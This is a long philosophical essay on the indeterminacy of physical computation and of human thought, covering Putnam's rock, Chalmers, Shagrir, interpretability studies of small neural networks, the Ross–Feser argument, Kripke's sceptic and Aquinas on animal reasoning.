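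Putnam's method is easy to apply to a rock. Suppose an automaton passes through the states A, B, A, B in four seconds. A rock lying in the open is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because its temperature and the vibrations of its molecules keep changing. If its states in those four seconds are r1, r2, r3 and r4, we can define "being in A" as being in r1 or r3, and "being in B" as being in r2 or r4. The rock then goes from A to B to A to B, as the automaton's rules require. The same method works for longer runs, with more of the rock's states in each definition.

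Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argues that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern of their movements has the same structure as WordStar, an early word processor. If such arguments succeed, saying that a calculator computes doesn't distinguish it from the desk underneath it. But *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that we ordinarily distinguish calculators, which compute, from rocks and raindrops, which don't.

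David Chalmers replied that Putnam matches the automaton only with what actually happened, while an automaton's rules also cover what would have happened under other conditions. For example, even if both inputs to an AND gate stay high all day, its output must be able to drop if either input does. Putnam's list for the rock doesn't guarantee that the rock would follow the automaton's rules if conditions had been different.

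Chalmers realised that this requirement isn't enough for automata that have no inputs. A rock with a clock and a dial inside could meet it, because the clock would run through an endless series of new states whatever else happened, and the dial would provide the alternative starting points. He therefore also required the automaton's states to have parts, with a separate region of the physical system for each part and the right causal connections between the regions. An 8-bit adder has a place for each binary digit, and changing the voltage in one place changes the output according to the rules for carrying. A rock is very unlikely to have a matching arrangement.

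A reader commenting on Feser's *Science, computers, and Aristotle* (2017) uses Chalmers's ideas against Searle. The reader argues that a robot's behavior depends on the voltages in its memory, not on the path of each atom, so we can find the states that matter by checking which physical differences have different effects, without interpreting anything. This is a good reply to Searle's wall example, but it doesn't settle whether our gate computes AND or OR, because the gate has all the causal structure that each requires. Chalmers can accept this, because on his account one system may implement several computations.

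Searle himself allowed that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he saw a deeper problem, which he sets out in a summary that another reader of the same post reproduces. He argues that computation is the manipulation of symbols, but being a symbol is not a physical property, and neither is being the same symbol as another. We therefore assign computation to physical things rather than discover it in them. He concludes that the question "Is the brain a digital computer?" has no clear meaning, and neither does "Is it a book?"

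In the same summary, Searle grants that some physical systems are much better suited to computational use than others, which is why we build them. This concession limits what his argument can show. We can use the gate for AND or for OR but not for XOR. Although we assign the names "1" and "0", the gate's pattern of causes and effects determines which assignments work, and that pattern would be the same even if nobody had ever used the gate.

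Feser thinks Searle's critics have failed to refute him, but he also thinks there are good arguments for computation in nature. In his view, a brain or a genome could really process information if natural things have ends of their own, as Aristotle held. He thinks a calculator has no end of its own, so this argument does not apply to it.

Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, approaches the problem through scientific explanation. He admits that we can describe anything that changes state as computing something. We could regard an object lowered into water as computing Archimedes's principle, or a cyclist pumping up a tyre as computing the ideal-gas law. But he holds that to justify saying a system computes a function, we must break the function into simpler steps and match each step with a change in the system. The steps must also form a procedure that would work for other problems of the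 same kind.

Dietrich compares two devices that output products. Given 4 × 7, the first adds up four sevens, while the second looks up 28 in a stored table. He says only the first is a multiplier, because someone had to work out the products before building the second. His test uses the device's inner workings, as Ross's critics wanted. But he also says each step requires an interpretation of the states at its beginning and end, so we have to choose again between 1 and 0 at every step, down to the single gate. He adds that an explanation's success depends partly on what theorists understand and find satisfactory, though he thinks this is true of all explanation.

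### Mechanisms and what they represent

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a physical system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to process certain kinds of state according to a rule. The rule concerns only the differences between the states, so the states can be voltages, gear positions or something else. Shagrir (2022) reports in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that Piccinini's account does not require the states to represent anything. On this account, rocks don't compute because nothing in a rock has the function of processing such states.

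Oron Shagrir uses an example to argue that a mechanism can leave open which computation it performs. As *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* describes it, a system S receives signals from two sensors and controls an arm. In one scenario, the arm moves if at least one sensor is stimulated, so we would call S an OR gate. In the other, it moves only if both are, so we would call S an AND gate. S could be the same in both scenarios if, for example, it puts out one volt for each stimulated sensor. An arm motor that starts at 1 volt would then give OR, and one that needs 2 volts would give AND.

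In this example, the question is whether to group the middle voltage with the high one or the low one. With our first gate, the grouping was clear and only the names of the groups were undecided. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that philosophers have treated two problems as one. The first kind of indeterminacy they describe concerns how to group physical states and match them with abstract ones.

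Piccinini can reply that we should look at the larger mechanism to which S belongs. If the motor starts at 1 volt, then 1 volt and 2 volts have the same effect on the arm and belong together. This is a physical fact, whatever the voltages represent. The theologian and philosopher Brian Leftow similarly suggested that the brain's physical surroundings might supply information that isn't in the brain alone. Feser answers Leftow that Kripke's point about malfunction also applies to the larger system, since even the entire physical universe might contain a malfunctioning component.

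The larger mechanism settles how physical states are grouped, but not which group is called 1 and which is called 0. Suppose the arm moves only when both sensors are stimulated. If 1 stands for "stimulated" and "moving", the system computes AND. If 1 stands for "not stimulated" and "still", it computes OR, because the arm stays still when at least one sensor is not stimulated. Any machinery we add has states that need labels too.

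On Shagrir's account, a computing system implements a formal structure, some of its physical states represent things in a target domain, and its operations preserve relations among those things. If a system implements several formal structures at once, what its states represent helps determine which of them is the computation. Shagrir can accept that every physical system could perform some computation in suitable circumstances, but he denies that stomachs, hurricanes and rocks actually compute, because their states don't represent anything.

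Knowing what a circuit's states represent helps fix the computation more for adders than for simple gates. Consider a lift with a sensor on each of its two doors, where a high voltage from a sensor represents a closed door and a high output means that the lift may move. We can describe the circuit as AND, because the lift may move only if both doors are closed. But a low voltage also represents an open door, and a low output means that the lift must stay, so we can describe the same circuit as OR, because the lift must stay if either door is open. These descriptions are equivalent and both true of the lift, so we can still choose between them even when we know what every voltage represents. The 8-bit adder leaves less freedom, because if the patterns represent 200 and 100, they don't represent 55 and 155.

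Shagrir assumes representation without trying to explain where it comes from, so his account is compatible with the maker claim but doesn't require it. In the reply to him, representational content is treated as a gloss, roughly a way of describing a system that helps theorists explain what it does. According to the reply's author, Shagrir responds that the choice between AND and OR would then be partly a gloss too.

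Joe Dewhurst, one of the critics whom Shagrir answers, proposes instead to identify a computation by the physical states and transitions alone. On this view, the gate performs one computation, and AND and OR are two ways of describing it. But then a mechanical adder and an electronic one, which have no voltages in common, seem to perform different computations, whereas Ross began from the fact that they can do the same sum. To count them as performing the same computation, we have to describe the transitions more abstractly. For the gate, we could say that one of its two states appears at the output only when it is present at both inputs. This description leaves out the voltages, and it is true of both AND, where the state is 1, and OR, where the state is 0. A circuit of this kind seems to fix what AND and OR have in common.

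Some philosophers think there is nothing to find beyond this. In the publisher's summary of Copeland and Shagrir (2026), *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, a case counts as indeterminate only if no fact settles which of several functions the system is computing. But the choice between descriptions needn't be arbitrary. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, argue that the methods scientists use to confirm physical hypotheses can also single out one computational description of a cognitive system. Scientists could use such methods to learn what S is connected to and which description best explains its role, but no measurement could favour AND over OR for the first gate, because the two descriptions predict the same voltages.

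### Three levels

*More on the Ross/Feser argument* argues that meanings are irrelevant to whether a machine adds. Addition in base ten is a procedure for rearranging digits, and almost any ten distinguishable marks or objects can serve as the digits. A machine can carry out this procedure determinately, whatever its designers and users have in mind. On this view, Ross and Feser are stipulating that real addition requires understanding.

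The objection is right that what anyone thinks about a working adder has no effect on the patterns it produces. But to apply the procedure for adding 7 and 5 to a machine, we have to know which of its states are the 7 and the 5. The machine's structure helps us identify them only if we already know that the circuit adds. Zero is the only number that leaves every other number unchanged when we add it, and in the 8-bit adder only the pattern of eight low voltages behaves like that, so if the circuit adds, this pattern must be 0. On the inverted reading, where a low voltage is a 1, the same pattern stands for 255 and the circuit gives one more than the sum.

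Even if we grant that the circuit adds modulo 256, we may not know which numbers it is adding. Suppose it tracks a rotating platform, and a full turn is 256 steps. One engineer measures angles clockwise and reads the patterns as 200, 100 and 44. Another measures them anticlockwise and reads the same patterns as 56, 156 and 212. Both engineers are using the circuit for modular addition, since 200 + 100 is 44 more than a full turn and 56 + 156 is 212.

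So we can ask three questions about a circuit: which physical states follow which, what logical or mathematical function it computes, and which numbers its states denote. Below are the answers according to the accounts discussed so far.

| Account | State transitions | Logical function | Numbers denoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam's and Searle's arguments | Physics fixes the changes, but we can group them to suit almost any program | Physics doesn't fix it; for Searle, observers assign it | Physics doesn't fix them |
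| Chalmers | Causal structure fixes them, including those that would occur with other inputs | Causal structure limits the candidates, but may allow several | They play no part in what makes something a computation |
| Piccinini | The mechanism and its surroundings fix them | The mechanism, its surroundings and what it is for fix it | Computing doesn't require them |
| Dewhurst | Physical structure fixes them | It isn't part of the computation's identity | They aren't part of it either |
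| Shagrir | Physics fixes them, but they may fit several formal structures | What the states represent helps to fix it | Representation fixes them, and the account takes representation as given |
| *More on the Ross/Feser argument* | The mechanism fixes them | The mechanism fixes it, as a procedure for rearranging symbols | They make no difference |

The indeterminacy claim is strongest for numbers and weakest for state transitions, at least if we count what a circuit would do as a physical fact about it. No one in the table thinks the circuit alone makes a pattern stand for 200 rather than 56. The dispute is mostly about the middle column, but anyone who says the machine itself added 68 and 57 must also address the last column. One could say that the machine added in the sense of rearranging symbols, and that something outside it made the symbols stand for 68 and 57.

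### Rival explanations of small neural networks

The argument about logic gates concerns circuits that engineers designed from a diagram. An artificial neural network is made of layers of simple units, called neurons, which combine numbers from the previous layer and pass on the result. Training sets the strengths of the connections, and no one decides in advance which neuron will act as which gate. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to recover an understandable algorithm from the trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the standards used in this field allow only one explanation.

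Researchers trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. A system can build XOR from simpler operations in more than one way, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". For the researchers, an explanation identifies which simpler operations the network uses and where in the network they happen. The network was small enough for them to search it almost exhaustively.

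In one search, researchers first ran every possible sub-network (or "circuit") by itself, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that fit the activity of the neurons in each circuit, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

In the other search, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced an intermediate value in the algorithm with the value it would have had for a different input, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, at least one for each.

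None of these totals comes from the AND/OR relabelling, because Méloux and colleagues did not count a swap of 0 and 1 as a new interpretation. Their method does allow different groupings of activity levels, like those in Shagrir's example. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count both 0.5 and 0.9 as 1, and AND if we count only 0.9 as 1. With the robot arm, the motor's threshold determined the grouping. In a neural network, the next neuron may respond differently to all three values, so neither grouping has to correspond to anything in the network.

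Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. These medians exclude networks for which the researchers found no explanation. The counts from the first search are too low, since the researchers examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation of the first kind, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match of the second kind. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

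They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

These findings count against the assumption that we can tell which program a machine is running by looking inside it. Oerter and *More on the Ross/Feser argument* both make this assumption in some form. Méloux and colleagues knew the strength of every connection and could alter any neuron. Oerter's example of a stored program was an easier case, because a trained network contains no separate list of instructions to read.

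On all the rival explanations, however, the network computes XOR, because the researchers decided beforehand which inputs and outputs counted as 0 and 1. The explanations describe different ways of computing XOR, which give the same result in all four cases and so aren't incompossible functions in Ross's sense. The study is therefore evidence, at most, that it is indeterminate how the network computes XOR, not whether it does.

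Even that doesn't follow directly. A circuit that still computes XOR after researchers remove everything else is sufficient for XOR, but the intact network may not rely on that circuit alone. Similarly, a table with six legs might stand on several different sets of four, but it is standing on all six. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards that would require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. Such standards might eliminate most of the candidates, though the researchers doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would leave only one. They also say that we may not need a unique explanation if our aim is to predict and control what a network does.

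Counting explanations for some small networks cannot establish Ross's claim about every physical process, and the researchers warn that large language models may behave differently from the small networks they studied. But trying to find one definite computation in a brain by examining its neurons raises a similar difficulty. Fresco and colleagues take seriously the possibility that one brain structure performs several cognitive functions, each by a different computation.

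## Whether human thought is determinate

If a calculator doesn't add, because nothing in it excludes every rival to addition, then people add only if something in them does exclude the rivals. Ross thinks that people do add. He supports this by describing what happens when someone squares a number or draws a conclusion, and by arguing that denying it has unacceptable consequences.

### Squaring 4

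Someone who adds four fours and writes 16 has written the square of 4, but on Ross's account she hasn't squared anything. To square 4, she has to think in the form N × N = N², so that any other number could replace 4 without changing what she is doing. The whole function is then present in that one act, and doesn't consist in the list of numbers and their squares, which he calls "the logical tail of the comet". She will never get through most of that list, but he thinks this matters no more than his inability to reason in Portuguese.

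Ross's other main example is modus ponens, as in "If it is raining, the streets are wet; it is raining; so the streets are wet." An argument is valid if its form rules out true premises with a false conclusion. Ross infers that anyone who reasons validly, even once, must be using a form that preserves truth in every case. He argues that if no fact settled whether a person was using modus ponens or a pattern that fails in some case nobody will ever consider, even their reasoning about the rain would not be valid. He adds in a footnote that valid arguments also fit invalid patterns, such as "P, therefore C", but are still valid as long as they are determinately of some valid form.

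This is a strict standard. A person who makes a mistake may still be adding, but Ross says that someone guessing, estimating or "following a routine or algorithm" is doing something else. Most of us learned to add by following a routine for columns of digits, so much everyday arithmetic may fail his test. Richard Wein, commenting under a post by Oerter, asks whether children who have learned their times tables by rote are not multiplying. He thinks a process that fairly reliably gives the right result is all we need. In *Purity of Form and Function* (2013), a guest post on Oerter's blog Somewhat Abnormal, Wein denies that we need to realise any "pure forms" and doubts that the idea is coherent. He suggests that the only verbal forms are those we observe in speech, writing and conscious thought, and that unconscious physical processes produce them.

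The difference Ross has in mind is real. A child who has only memorised the squares up to 12 × 12 is stuck at 13, while a child who understands squaring knows how to go on, even if she makes a mistake. Wein can say, however, that these are two different physical abilities. Ross has to show that the second child's ability determines the answer in every case, but we can observe it only in the cases she could manage.

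### Four costs of denying it

Ross imagines a critic who says that we only simulate addition, and that this is no odder than the lack of perfect triangles in the world. He answers that the cost of saying so is "astronomical". Feser divides the cost into four parts:

1. It is wildly implausible that nobody has ever really added two numbers or used modus ponens.
2. The denial is hard to square with the existence of mathematics and logic, which natural science also relies on.
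3. None of our arguments would be valid, including any argument that thought is indeterminate.
4. To deny that we add, we have to grasp exactly what adding is, and so have a determinate thought.

Feser finds it implausible to deny that human thought is determinate, and says we should accept the denial only if the reasons for it are more obviously correct than our conviction that we add. But that conviction doesn't cover whether an act of adding settles sums too long for anyone to write down. Someone who says that people add in the same sense as calculators, only with more understanding, rejects Ross's account of adding but still accepts that we add. Feser's objection applies instead to someone who accepts Ross's account and then says that nobody ever adds.

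The second problem is for philosophers like Quine and Dennett, who appeal to natural science for their conclusions about meaning. Feser objects that science presupposes mathematics, and mathematics presupposes determinate thought. But engineers design bridges with calculators, which on Ross's view only simulate addition. If simulated addition is good enough for bridges, the success of science doesn't show that the engineers themselves do more than simulate it. Pure mathematics is harder for the critic to explain. Ross mentions proofs that the propositional calculus, a simple system of logic, is complete, meaning that its rules can derive every logical truth expressible in it. A machine can check such a proof line by line, but the result is about infinitely many formulas, and the critic still has to explain what it is for a person to understand "every".

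Dillard answered the charge about validity in his 2014 reply, which Feser quotes. He supposes that a naturalist like Quine states his claims in a formal language, and argues that whether one sentence of this language follows from others has nothing to do with human thinking. Feser replies that this misses the point. Modus ponens may be valid whatever people are like, but if thought is indeterminate, there is no fact about whether anyone's reasoning follows modus ponens or some invalid pattern. A valid argument could then exist without ever giving anyone a reason to believe its conclusion.

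Feser is right that a person has to follow an argument to be justified by it. But consider a quus-like rival to modus ponens that gives the same conclusion for arguments of fewer than a billion words and the opposite conclusion for longer ones. Both rules give the same result for every argument a person could ever read, so her conclusion about the wet streets follows from her premises even if no fact settles which rule she is using. Ross's footnote already allows that a good argument can also fit a bad pattern. Feser could ask what she means by "if", since an odd enough meaning would make the argument invalid. The critic therefore has to say that the possible meanings of "if" all agree in the cases people can reach. If they do, the indeterminacy of thought doesn't undermine our actual arguments, and we lose only the claim that our reasoning settles the cases beyond our reach.

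### Does the denial refute itself?

Feser considers the last of the four problems the most direct and fatal. He argues that you can't coherently deny that we ever add unless you determinately grasp what adding would be. Ross uses the same reasoning against someone who says only that we might be simulating addition. To be mistaken about whether you are adding, you must have a clear idea of addition, and having that idea is already a determinate thought.

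But we often deny things without an exact grasp of the words we use. A woman who knows only that castling is some chess move with a king and a rook can truthfully say that she has never castled. Ross could answer that her word gets its exact meaning from players who know the rules, so somebody must grasp it exactly. This is a fair answer about chess, but the sceptic and Ross disagree about whether anybody has such a grasp of addition.

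The sceptic can also point to vague words. "Nobody in this nursery class is tall" is true even if no fact settles exactly where tallness begins, because it is true wherever we draw the line. Suppose that "add" is similarly indeterminate between adding and some remote version of quadding. The sceptic says that nobody determinately adds, and he would say the same of quadding. His denial is therefore true on both readings, and he doesn't need to know which one he means. Even if Ross is right that "what is denied would be indeterminate" if our judgments weren't definite, the denial can still be true on all its readings.

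Ross could raise the same difficulty about the other words in the denial, such as "nobody" and "not". If their possible meanings differed enough, the sceptic's sentence would be true on some readings and false on others, and he would have failed to make a claim. So he has to limit how indeterminate his own words are, and it isn't obvious that he can do so without a definite idea of those limits.

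Even if the sceptic can't definitely assert that thought is indeterminate, it doesn't follow that thought is determinate. Nobody can truly say aloud "No one is speaking", but it is sometimes true that no one is speaking. Perhaps the indeterminacy of thought could likewise be true although nobody could definitely assert it. Feser says that the indeterminacy of thought is incoherent and can't be true even in principle. That conclusion requires the premise that the sceptic has succeeded in denying something definite, which the sceptic needn't grant. The argument may leave the sceptic with nothing to say, but it doesn't prove him wrong. In the end Ross has to fall back on his statement that we add, reason and conjoin, and "can be sure of that".

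### The content fallacy

The self-defeat argument also draws a conclusion about what a thought is like from what it is about. Robert Pasnau, a historian of medieval philosophy, calls this kind of mistake the "content fallacy", and Feser discusses whether Aquinas and Ross commit it. If Bob is thinking about a red sports car, it doesn't follow that his thought is red. Pasnau objects that when Aquinas argues from our knowledge of universals, he infers what the intellect is like from what it thinks about. Pasnau did not make the charge against Ross, but others have, saying that a thought about a determinate function needn't be determinate itself.

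Feser replies that both arguments have a different form:

1. The objects of thought have a certain property, which entails that they are immaterial.
2. Thought itself also has this property.
3. So thought is immaterial.

For Aquinas the property is universality. The universal circle applies to every circle, and so does our thought about circles when we do geometry. For Ross the property is determinacy, because modus ponens, as logicians study it, is determinate, and some of our thinking is determinately of that form.

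The reconstructed argument is valid, but the second premise needs support, and thought must have the property in the same sense as its object. A road sign with the outline of a deer is made of steel, yet it applies to deer in general. Feser could reply that the sign applies to deer only because drivers read it that way, while a concept applies to things in its own right. Universality alone would then not show that something is immaterial. He would also need the distinction between original and derived intentionality, and a reason to think nothing physical could have the original kind.

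Ross can answer the objection more easily when it concerns adding or inferring. Someone who reasons by modus ponens does more than think about it, since her reasoning itself has that form. But someone who denies that we add is thinking about addition without adding, so Ross must also count "defining addition" and "conceiving modus ponens" as pure functions. That depends on his wider claim that all thought is determinate, which he admits is "harder to make cogent" than the claim about mathematics and logic.

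Ross supports the wider claim by arguing that every thought could have other instances. Someone else might have believed or hoped the same thing, so the two of them must share something definite. He adds that asserting can't be "halfway" between opposed forms. But two people can share the thought that a friend is going bald, even though no exact number of hairs makes it true. Ross might reply that the act of asserting is definite even when its content is vague. That would not help him against the sceptic, because having a determinate idea of addition is a matter of content.

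### Kripke's sceptic and the mind

Ramos-Díaz, in *From Indeterminacy to Immateriality*, calls the reasoning "the Kripke-Ross argument", but Kripke's sceptic accepts only half of it. He finds no fact about the mind, just as he finds none about the calculator, that makes it true that someone meant plus. If the words "I mean plus, not quus" went through her head, he asks what she meant by "plus" there. Ross thinks that Kripke gets the order of explanation backwards. Ross starts from the fact that we add and concludes that we are not just physical objects, whereas the sceptic concludes that there is no such fact because he cannot find what makes it addition.

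Feser has already conceded that mental pictures and feelings can't settle what she meant. This leaves the possibility that meaning addition is a *sui generis* state, one not made up of anything simpler. Feser reports that Kripke thought this answer might be impossible to refute but called it "desperate" because it leaves the state completely mysterious. The state would have to be a finite thing in a finite mind, and Kripke asks how any such thing could rule out a quus-like interpretation.

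Feser answers that this begs the question. A picture or a word can be separated from its meaning, since we can describe the ink or the sound without saying what it stands for. Kripke and his followers assume that the state of meaning addition could also be separated from its content. On the *sui generis* view, it can't be, because the state just is meaning addition. Feser adds, following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that Kripke has really shown that it is absurd to try to explain meaning in terms of something else.

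Scholastic philosophers had described something similar long before Kripke. Feser takes from them a distinction between material and formal signs. A material sign, such as smoke for fire or a striped pole for a barber's shop, is a thing in its own right apart from what it signifies. A concept is a formal sign, which has no nature except to be about something. The twentieth-century logicians Francis Parker and Henry Veatch argued that there must be formal signs. We learn what a material sign means from other signs, as when we look up a word in a dictionary. If all signs were material, this would go on forever, so some signs must simply be their meanings.

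If concepts are formal signs, Pasnau's objection also loses much of its force, because a concept then has no hidden nature that might differ from its content. But the regress argument shows only that we must understand some signs without consulting others, not that anything in the mind has no nature besides its meaning. A materialist can say that the regress stops with the way a child learns her first words, from people who point at things and correct her.

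Kripke's question about finitude is how a single act, in the mind of someone who will think only so many thoughts, can settle infinitely many cases. This question, too, is more than a prejudice in favour of explaining meaning by something else, and Ross raises much the same one about calculators. In a footnote, Ross calls our capacity "selective" rather than successive. He says we can't work through every theorem of arithmetic, but we could understand any one of them, apart from accidents such as its length. This describes what the capacity would have to be like but doesn't explain how a finite mind has it. Feser rightly says that some mystery about meaning is far better than incoherence, but if the sceptic's position isn't incoherent, Feser needs another reason to accept the mystery.

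### Living with indeterminate content

Some philosophers accept that human thought has no fully determinate content. Feser reports that Dennett counts Donald Davidson, Richard Rorty, Wilfrid Sellars and several others as sharing this view with Quine and himself. Quine holds that the problem of translating "gavagai" also arises in our own language, because our behaviour doesn't fix whether we mean rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. Searle treats this conclusion as a refutation of Quine because, he says, each of us knows which we mean. He adds that the example makes sense to us only because we can already tell those meanings apart.

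One can make a case for indeterminate content without Quine's behaviourism. Of two sisters, one might add while the other quadds with a threshold so large that no one could ever write it down. Both would say with equal confidence that they are adding. If there is a fact about which sister is adding, it makes no difference to anything either of them will ever say, do or feel. A fact that makes no difference was also a problem for Dillard when he suggested that an adder's function might be a further physical fact. Ross would say that the first sister knows what she means. But the second sister will say the same about herself, and if she can be wrong, it is hard to see how the first can rule out being wrong too.

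We would still need to explain what we are doing when we say that a child has learned to add. Kripke's "sceptical solution", which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is that nothing makes such a statement true, but we are entitled to make it when the child's answers agree with those of the community. In Quine's version, we can count her as meaning what we mean if her words don't provoke "bizarreness reactions" in us, such as blank stares. Dillard suggested in 2011 that Ross's opponents could adopt one of these solutions. In a passage that Feser quotes from the 2014 reply, Dillard says that the naturalist can allow that we mean and understand things "in the minimal sense".

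Feser replies with arguments whose validity doesn't match people's reactions to them. "Either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue; 2 + 2 is not 5; so the sky is blue" is valid, but it strikes beginners as bizarre. Many people accept "If it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; so it is raining," which is invalid. These examples would refute someone who thought that people's reactions determine whether an argument is valid. Dillard doesn't seem to hold this view, since he bases validity on the formal language and uses people's reactions only to say when someone means something.

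Feser's other objection is that reactions have no more determinate meaning than words. Searle similarly asks how Kripke can know that by "agreement" he means agreement and not "quagreement". A defender can answer that a blank stare may make a speaker stop and recheck her sum, even if no fact settles exactly what the stare means. So a practice of correction could work among people whose thoughts were all somewhat indeterminate. To present this practice as a theory of meaning, however, the defender has to use words like "correct" and "agree", and again has to hope that those words' possible meanings don't differ in ways that matter.

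The philosopher Paul Churchland goes further and gives up judgments as the basic units of thought. According to Feser, Churchland holds in *Plato's Camera* (2012) that the basic unit of cognition is a pattern of activity across a population of neurons. These patterns can represent things better or worse, but they can't be true or false. Feser objects that this changes the subject. As a reply to Ross, it does, because Ross asked how a physical process could be a valid inference, and Churchland describes processes that aren't inferences in the usual sense. Scientists have sometimes been right to replace a question, but to justify replacing this one, Churchland would have to show that we could do without the notion of a valid argument, even when we assess his own arguments.

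### Hilda and the machine

Oerter argues that Ross treats people and machines unequally. In a passage that Feser quotes, Oerter considers Hilda, a human who can add. He says every premise Ross uses to show that a computer can't add is also true of Hilda, so if the argument works, she can't add either. Since Ross says people do add, his position would contradict itself.

Feser answers by setting out the whole argument, which in outline is:

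1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.
4. Machines are purely physical, so they don't engage in formal thinking.
5. We do engage in formal thinking, so we are not purely physical.

The machine's inability to add follows from the agreed premise that it is purely physical. The same conclusion about Hilda would follow only if she were purely physical, which is the point in dispute. Feser therefore accuses Oerter of begging the question. He says Ross starts from the assumption that Hilda engages in formal thinking and concludes, rather than assumes, that she is more than physical.

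This is a good reply to the charge of contradiction, but it depends on using "formal thinking" in the same sense throughout. In the everyday sense, formal thinking includes doing sums, and Oerter can agree that Hilda does them. Then the first premise is doubtful, because people might do sums without settling every possible case. If we define formal thinking as thinking that settles every case, the first premise is true by definition, but someone like Wein will deny that we engage in it. So Oerter can restate his objection by asking how we know that Hilda meets this standard. He makes a related point about meaning in a 2013 post on his blog, Somewhat Abnormal. Kripke's argument leads to scepticism about whether people, as well as machines, mean anything. Oerter says that if Ross were talking about meaning, he would have to explain how to accept this scepticism for machines and avoid it for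 people. Ross doesn't explain this, so Oerter concludes that his subject is functions and not meaning. Feser does take the argument to be about meaning, so his version needs the explanation.

Ross can say that each of us knows from our own case that we meet the standard. Hilda may then know that she adds, but her teacher has only Hilda's answers and behaviour to go on, and Ross allows that right answers don't always show that a person has the ability. Dillard made a related objection in 2014, quoted by Feser, that Ross's view seems to open "an unbridgeable gulf between thinking and behavior". It would even leave me unable to tell whether I was adding or quadding yesterday. Feser replies that I can remember yesterday's thoughts as well as yesterday's behaviour, and that everyone faces the problem of other minds. Dillard faces it too, because he thinks that meaning might be physical and yet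 impossible to work out from the physical facts. Hilda's teacher can also point out that Hilda is the same kind of creature as she is and learned arithmetic in the same way. That gives the teacher some reason to credit Hilda with her own sort of understanding, a reason she doesn't have with a calculator.

Mistakes also raise the question of parity between humans and machines. Hilda gets some sums wrong, and a reader commenting on Feser's post asks why we should still say she is definitely adding. Another reader answers that her errors are errors only because she intended to add. A calculator has no intentions, so the two cases differ if Hilda's intention is determinate. If it isn't, her wrong answers might be correct values of some other function, just as the machine's might be.

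Vincent Torley's comment on Feser's article raises a problem for Aristotelians in particular. On Feser's view, the brain has natural ends, while a computer's functions come from outside. So even if a calculator's physical properties don't determine whether it is adding, something about the brain might determine whether a person is. This is a serious objection to applying Kripke's point about malfunction to brains. If a cow's nature can make it true that the cow is sick, Hilda's nature might make it true that her brain is malfunctioning when she writes 5 for 68 + 57. To answer this, Feser would have to rely on his claim that natural ends are too coarse to single out one content. If a brain's natural end were to get sums right in the range useful to human life, that end would not distinguish addition from a function that differed from it only far beyond that range. His case against a physical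 account of Hilda therefore depends on the claim that her thinking does distinguish them.

### What would follow about the thinker

Ross concludes that if both premises are true, some thinking is "not wholly" physical. He says that a thought may be impossible without feeling or sense, just as a gesture is impossible without bodily movement. Going for a walk, for example, is a single act that he says is as much a way of thinking as a way of moving. He rejects only the view that thought is nothing more than a physical process or a function of one.

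Feser explains the role of the brain by comparing thoughts with sentences. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, which is not identical to the ink in either sentence. Yet if we smudge the ink enough, the sentence no longer conveys anything. In the same way, brain damage can stop someone from thinking even if thought is more than brain activity. Aquinas observed that injury to the bodily organ of imagination prevents a person from understanding things he knew before. So the fact that thought depends on the brain does not refute Ross, although it doesn't support him either, since a materialist expects the same thing.

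Ross's view differs from that of René Descartes, who held that mind and body are two distinct substances and that the mind could exist without the body. In the online text of his chapter, Ross says that a person is one being who essentially has both bodily and immaterial states, not a being divided into a material part and an immaterial part. Feser's Aristotelian tradition also draws the line between material and immaterial differently from Descartes. Modern arguments in the style of Descartes often start from the feel of pain or the look of red, which Feser counts as bodily.

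The two views are closer on death. Ross holds that a single immaterial principle accounts for both the bodily and the immaterial states of a person, and that the body's failure is not enough to destroy her. To establish this, the argument about addition needs a further premise, which Ross states, that immaterial activities must have an immaterial principle to explain them. A property dualist could accept that adding is not wholly physical but reject that premise. On this view, the brain is the only thing that thinks, but some of its properties aren't physical.

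Any version of the conclusion also has to explain how Hilda's thought affects what she writes. Feser suggests that the activity of her neurons and the activity of her intellect are the matter and form of a single event, roughly as bronze and shape belong to a single statue, so the intellect is not a separate thing that has to push the neurons. This leaves open whether her neurons, following the ordinary laws of physics, would have moved her pen to write 125 whichever function she had in mind. If they would, it is unclear what her determinate thought contributed to the written answer. If they wouldn't, the physics of her brain is incomplete, which scientists could in principle test.

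## Aquinas on tools, clocks and borrowed power

If Hilda adds and the calculator doesn't, we still have to explain why the calculator behaves as if it did. It carries digits from one column to the next in the right order and arrives at 125, as someone who understood addition would. Aquinas discussed the same kind of puzzle about a dog.

### The hound, the arrow and the clock

In the question on choice in New Advent's *Summa Theologiae*, an English edition of his main theological work, Aquinas asks whether animals without reason can choose. One argument that they can uses the example of a hound chasing a stag to a crossroads with three roads ahead. The hound sniffs at the first two roads, finds no scent on either, and takes the third without sniffing. It seems to have reasoned that the stag took one of the three roads and didn't take the first or the second, so it must have taken the third.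 This ancient example is usually known as Chrysippus's dog, after a Stoic philosopher.

This inference is as formal as modus ponens. If the hound really makes it, Ross's argument should apply to hounds too, and something in them would not be wholly physical. Aquinas denies that the hound reasons, and Feser, who counts a dog's desires as wholly material, would want to deny it too.

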